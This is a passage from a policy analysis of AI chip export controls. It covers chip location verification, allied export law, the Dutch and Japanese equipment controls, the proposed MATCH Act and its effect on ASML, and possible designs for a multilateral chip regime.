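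Withholding chips from a customer is a business decision if Nvidia chooses to do it, but a sanction on a foreign firm if BIS orders it, though a mild one that ends when the customer accounts for its chips. Nvidia has a commercial reason to forgive a large customer, so it needs to face the threat of a domestic penalty if it keeps supplying one that has failed to account for its chips. Verification therefore still depends on sanctions of some kind. It could best replace the broadest ones, because a government that can tell which data centre lost its chips has less reason to punish all of Malaysia.

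### Security, privacy and foreign trust

Any system that lets outsiders send queries to a chip gives attackers a new target, and a register of the world's AI chips would be worth stealing. Supporters can reply that the timing method needs only a narrow exchange of signed messages, and that chips such as Nvidia's H100 already have the protected area it would use. This only partly answers the concern, because Ansari describes repeated flaws in similar protected areas on Intel's processors. Independent experts should therefore test the software before Commerce makes it compulsory.

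How much privacy a company loses depends on the method. A timing check reveals roughly where a chip is and whether it is switched on. Customer lists and usage records reveal who is developing what, and Nvidia could use them to favour some cloud companies over others. An accredited auditor could see these records and tell BIS only whether the company had broken a limit. Huizenga's amendment requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries that have strict privacy laws or require data to be stored domestically.

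The hardest problem is foreign trust. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had "backdoors", which Nvidia denied. Buyers in friendlier countries may also worry that Washington could later switch off a chip that reports its location to an American company. Researchers have proposed chips that could be restricted in this way, including some that would drop to 1 percent of their performance when a licence expired. Such a chip would enforce the rules without a court or a sanction, but Ansari expects many countries to reject it because a few chip-producing states could shut down other countries' data centres.

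Location checks don't need that power, and governments could make this easier to believe. Nvidia could publish the code for outsiders to inspect, and the host country could run some of the landmarks. Operators could also benefit from the checks. A data centre in Johor already needs an American licence for new chips, and its application would be stronger if it could prove that the last shipment was still there.

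## A shared regime among chip-supplying countries

A data centre in Johor will accept location checks only as long as no one offers comparable chips without them. Whether anyone does depends on a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and on how soon China can make such chips without those companies.

### Who could break the controls

Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors. These need high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. Chip factories use American, Japanese and Dutch machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on German suppliers, including Zeiss and Trumpf.

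If TSMC made processors for Huawei, China would have more AI chips within months, but the supply would end when TSMC stopped. If ASML sold it EUV machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC might need years to master them, but it could then make chips for a decade or more without another foreign sale. The MTCR's guidelines forbid exports of missile factories for a similar reason.

China could also become a rival supplier, but its output is still small. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Other estimates were higher, and output has probably grown since. For comparison, Megaspeed's reported purchases come to about 230,000 H100-equivalents, assuming a price of $20,000 each. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China smuggles or rents almost half of its AI computing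 power, so it has few chips to spare for foreign customers.

### What allied law can and can't do

BIS can restrict a sale because of what the item is, who is buying it, what the buyer will make with it, or what help the seller provides. America's allies can mostly restrict sales only because of what the item is, according to CSIS's 2025 study *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*.

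If ASML wants to sell a lithography machine to a Chinese chipmaker, the Dutch government can put that type of machine on its national list and require a licence, because EU law lets member states control additional items for reasons of public security or human rights. The government has no Entity List, so it would have to use sanctions law to restrict the sale of an unlisted spare part to the same company.

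Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can list forbidden buyers, but their powers are narrower than BIS's. Japan's list covers only organisations connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. When CSIS wrote, no ally had publicly listed Chinese AI and chip companies as the United States had, but Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list later that year, in June.

Allied controls on end uses and services are also mostly limited to weapons. In October 2022 BIS told Americans that helping China make advanced chips could count as supporting weapons of mass destruction, so they would need a licence. The allies don't read their own laws that way, so a Dutch engineer may be free to do work in a Chinese factory that an American colleague can't do without a licence. South Korea and Taiwan partly fill this gap with other laws, such as those protecting industrial secrets.

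No ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The lack of one mattered when Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019. According to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites, Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries.

The Netherlands and Japan can control items that Wassenaar doesn't, although CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter, argues otherwise. Both countries did so in 2023, using laws they already had. The main obstacle to restricting another type of machine is political.

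### How the Dutch and Japanese controls came about

The first Trump administration persuaded the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. In October 2022, the Biden administration went further and restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment to China, including some types that Dutch and Japanese companies also made. A US official admitted that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

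The three governments reportedly reached a deal early in 2023, and the Netherlands and Japan announced their plans in March. Japan's licence requirement for 23 types of equipment took effect in July, and the Dutch requirement followed in September. Chinese companies used the delay to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, though some of that increase might have happened anyway.

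The allied controls were also weaker than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told the Senate that the deal would not restrict Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping Chinese chipmakers, block particular buyers, or cover the production of chipmaking machines in China. Japan also reportedly declined to adopt a presumption of denial.

Washington then extended its own rules to some older ASML machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Dutch legislators complained that the United States had changed the rules unilaterally, according to Techzine's *Dutch government to question ASML export restrictions in Brussels*. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for the two models concerned, the 1970i and 1980i. This let it make the licensing decisions itself. China blamed American "coercion" for the requirement, according to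 Reuters' *China blames US ‘coercion’ for new Dutch export controls*.

In December 2024 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to equipment containing any chip made with American technology, which covers practically every modern machine. South Korean equipment and high-bandwidth memory also came under American rules. CSIS notes that South Korea might earn an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. As with quantum computers, an ally could avoid American licensing by licensing exports itself, but this time, if it didn't, the United States would directly control its companies' sales.

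### What the MATCH Act would do to allies' companies

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would make this approach compulsory. Its text is in both the House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill, according to Stan's *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (2026). Allies would have 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. Servicing machines in Chinese chip factories would require a licence. Foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt, which should benefit Samsung and SK Hynix. The rules would expire after five years.

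The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the version that members introduced in April, gives more detail about the method:

1. American officials list the machines that China can't make in large numbers and to the standard of the market leader.
2. Diplomats ask the allies to restrict those machines.
3. If an ally hasn't done so by the deadline, the United States claims jurisdiction over any such machine with American content, however little.
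4. It can lift the American control once the ally adopts its own, and must restore it within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its rules.

That version covered every DUV immersion machine, the type SMIC used to make advanced processors for Huawei. Congress has since softened the bill, but McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies can now sell to China.

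Control over the servicing of lithography machines gives the United States leverage it lacks with smuggled chips. A chip can run for years without its maker's help, but a lithography machine needs calibration, spare parts and software updates. Withholding this support would gradually reduce the value of the machines that China stockpiled in 2023.

Unlike the 1990 missile law, the MATCH Act would apply to sales that an ally's government had approved, so it would overrule friendly governments.

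ASML could lose a lot of business. Benson and Linafelter put China's share of its revenue at 27 percent in 2025. Members of the Dutch parliament put it at 33 percent in a question to the government, perhaps counting only machine sales, and noted that ASML expected the share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill could cost the company up to $9 billion in sales.

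The Netherlands has lobbied against the bill since at least June, when a minister raised it with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, according to Sterling and Alper's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. On 9 December the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington to try again to stop the bill.

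The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European exports had "no leakage". The second claim means that European companies follow European rules, and it may be true. But Congress is complaining that those rules still let China buy machines that help it make advanced chips.

### What pressure on allies costs

Benson and Linafelter's best evidence that pressure can backfire is the case of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of the company, partly because of American pressure linked to BIS's rule on affiliates. China retaliated, and the resulting chip shortage shut down Honda plants in Mexico. The United States then suspended the rule, even though the Dutch had taken a risk for it.

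The MATCH Act could expose allies to more retaliation of this kind. Benson and Linafelter also warn about memory chips, whose prices rose by around 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines. If the two companies produced less, computers would probably cost more everywhere, including for American data centres.

Supporters of the bill can point to earlier results of American pressure. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), its chairman describes the end of EUV sales as a success and DUV machines as the remaining gap. The letter cites reports that ASML planned to start shipping certain advanced machines to China by the end of 2026. Dutch and Japanese controls have consistently followed American ones, and we know of no case in which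 either government restricted a major tool before Washington asked.

Both sides are partly right, because they measure success differently. Pressure has been good at getting particular machines onto control lists, but it is much less likely to make Dutch officials share intelligence about a suspicious buyer or look closely at a licence application that the rules would allow. A law can require matching lists, whereas this kind of help is mostly voluntary. The committee version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), tried to address the problem by treating lax licensing as grounds for restoring American controls, though it would still be hard to prove that an ally had been lax.

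Allies can also see Washington trading away its own controls, and the H200 sales make it harder to ask ASML to give up its DUV sales. Governments have used export controls as bargaining chips before, as with the satellite licences of the 1990s, although CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that historically they never did.

### Missiles and AI chips compared

The MTCR's record doesn't apply directly to chips, because missile technology and chips differ in ways that affect how well a regime can work without sanctions.

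| Feature | Missiles | AI chips | Enforcement without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | 35 MTCR members, with China, Iran and North Korea outside | One dominant foundry, a few memory makers, one maker of EUV machines | Easier: fewer governments have to agree |
| Units sold | Often dozens in a deal | Hundreds of thousands in smuggling alone | Harder: officials can't follow every sale |
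| Civilian demand | Small, mainly for launching satellites | Most of the market | Harder: refusals cost more, though honest buyers have future supplies to lose |
| Obsolescence | Slow; countries were still copying old Scuds in the 1990s | Fast; a B200 has more than twice the processing score of an H100 | Easier: stolen chips lose value and buyers need new ones |
| Remote use | None | Routine, through cloud rental | Harder: the user can be in another country |
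| Detection | Satellites can see launchers and test flights | Chips fit in ordinary cargo | Harder, unless chips must prove where they are |
| Target's own production | Iran and North Korea learned to build their own | China makes AI chips but relies on foreign machines | Easier for now |

Rapid obsolescence also has a drawback, because a chip regime would need to revise its limits at least every year. CSIS estimates that adding an item to Wassenaar's lists can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. A chip limit adopted three years late would mostly cover hardware that leading companies were already replacing.

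The comparison is different for the machines that make chips. ASML sells a few hundred lithography machines a year, and the largest are about the size of a bus. Its engineers install and maintain them, so it usually knows where they are. Nobody can run one remotely for a barred customer without people at the factory noticing. A chip regime without penalties should therefore work best for machines, where the main danger is that a government openly approves a sale, and worst for finished chips, because even a fully cooperative government can miss a small reseller.

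### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitution

Many critics think export controls help China replace foreign technology. According to Benson and Linafelter, China began requiring chip factories in December 2025 to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. Each further American restriction gives those suppliers more captive customers. Once China no longer needs Western machines, threatening to withhold them achieves nothing, so Benson and Linafelter recommend exporting more to China to keep it dependent. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) similarly argues that excluding American firms from the whole Chinese market does more harm than good, though ITIF supports keeping advanced AI technology from the Chinese military.

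FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strong controls, replies that China's drive for its own chip industry began well before the American restrictions, with heavy state funding since 2014. China can also limit its dependence whatever Washington decides, by approving imports selectively or by making companies buy domestic chips as a condition of buying American ones (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). The timing of the equipment rule supports FDD's reply. The rule came in the same month that President Trump agreed to sell China the H200, so easier access evidently didn't persuade Beijing to stop building its own industry.

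China has made slow progress in lithography, the hardest part of the industry. Domestic machines meet only about 1 percent of its needs after more than a decade of state support. The necessary skill may take a long time to develop, even with funding. Or Chinese factories may have had little reason to try inferior local machines while they could buy ASML's, in which case tighter controls would speed up China's progress.

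Even if controls do speed up substitution, they can still leave China with fewer chips for several years. Suppose that without controls China would buy 1 million AI chips a year abroad and make 200,000 at home, with domestic output growing by 20 percent a year. Controls reduce the foreign supply to 300,000, through smuggling and renting, but raise domestic growth to 50 percent. If we call the first year 0, China has fewer new chips in year n as long as

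200,000 × (1.5ⁿ − 1.2ⁿ) < 700,000

This is true for the first five years. From the sixth year China gets more chips than it would have without controls, and by the end of the eighth it has made up the earlier shortfall. If controls raised domestic growth only to 30 percent, the change would come in the ninth year instead of the sixth.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out improvements in the chips and growth in what China would have bought. But they illustrate why the two sides can agree that controls encourage substitution and still disagree about the policy. Someone who expects the next five years to decide who leads in AI will accept a stronger Chinese industry later, while someone who expects the contest to last decades may not.

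Controls can also fail for reasons other than substitution. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that restricting hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. That is probably right, since Chinese developers already make good models with limited hardware. The objection is weaker if the aim is to limit how many of those models China can train and run.

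### Lessons from earlier agreements

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, looked for lessons in five security arrangements. They studied the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. They drew five lessons for AI:

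- An agreement needs strong verification. The biological weapons treaty had none, and it failed to detect a secret Soviet programme that defectors later exposed.
- The most capable states usually get extra power, balanced by seats for different regions. Countries with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board.
- Inspections have to protect secrets. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying the biological weapons treaty partly because it might expose companies' confidential information.
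- The rules must keep up with technology, which requires experts inside the institution.
- Benefits encourage countries to join. The IAEA helps its members with nuclear power, and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry.

The arguments for verification are strong, but the same cases show its limits. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors later confirmed violations. The agency could only report Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted close monitoring and limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors were still finding that Iran was complying. Iran later began to exceed the limits.

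The rewards in a chip agreement would be just as vulnerable to a change of president. How to respond to proven violations is the hardest question for a regime without sanctions, and Wasil and colleagues leave it largely to future research.

### Three designs for a chip regime

The first option is to keep national licensing and agree on a common list, as Wassenaar's members do, but without Russia. Officials already call this informal approach "Wassenaar minus one". The second is a club of supplier countries that shares chips with buyers who follow its rules. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed something similar, urging the Trump administration to replace the AI Diffusion Rule with revised country tiers, though Washington would assign countries to the tiers. The third is a treaty body with inspectors, like the IAEA.

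Most proposals leave the detailed rules open, so the table shows the form that each design would most plausibly take.

| | National licensing | Supplier club | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Consensus on the list; each government decides on its own sales | Suppliers set limits by majority and can object to one another's sales | An elected board votes, with reserved seats for leading AI powers |
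| Membership | Like-minded suppliers, without Russia or China | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, with buyers as associates | Open to all, and pointless without China and the United States |
| Information sharing | Refusals and some approved sales | Refusals, large customers and chip locations | Declared data centres and inspection reports |
| Consequence of a breach | Complaints; perhaps the loss of licence-free trade | Buyers lose future chips; suppliers lose parts or votes | A public finding, then referral to the UN Security Council |
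| Weakest point | A government that wants the sale can approve it | Members can't easily punish a supplier they all need | China and the United States can veto any UN penalty |

National licensing would be the easiest to start, because it needs no new institution and most of the governments have already adopted similar lists. A no-undercut rule like the MTCR's would improve it. Together, they might be enough to control chipmaking machines among governments that broadly agree about China. But the gaps in allied law would remain, and a government could still allow the sale of a machine it considers harmless.

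A supplier club could withhold future chips from buyers who broke its rules, but disciplining its own members would be harder. If the Netherlands broke the rules, the other members could stop supplying ASML with American light sources or German optics, but TSMC would soon run short of machines and Nvidia short of chips. The threat might prevent a blatant breach, such as selling EUV machines to SMIC, though nobody would carry it out over a few DUV machines.

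The regime would also have to bind the United States. If members could object to one another's sales, as in CoCom, the Dutch could object to Nvidia's H200 exports. Washington would dislike that, but the allies would then have a reason to accept American objections to ASML's sales. Without this right to object, the regime would differ little from the MATCH Act.

A treaty body would need a different purpose from the other two, because China won't join an organisation set up to keep chips away from it. China might accept inspections if it and the United States had both promised to limit some dangerous use of AI. Inspectors could then use records of chips and data centres to check that both were keeping the promise. If they found a violation by either country, the Security Council couldn't act, and each country would have to rely on the other's fear of losing the agreement.

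All three designs need officials who understand both chips and diplomacy, and the United States has fewer of them than it used to. Benson and Linafelter report that BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments, and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals. The MATCH Act would give the remaining officials 150 days to get the allies to align their controls.
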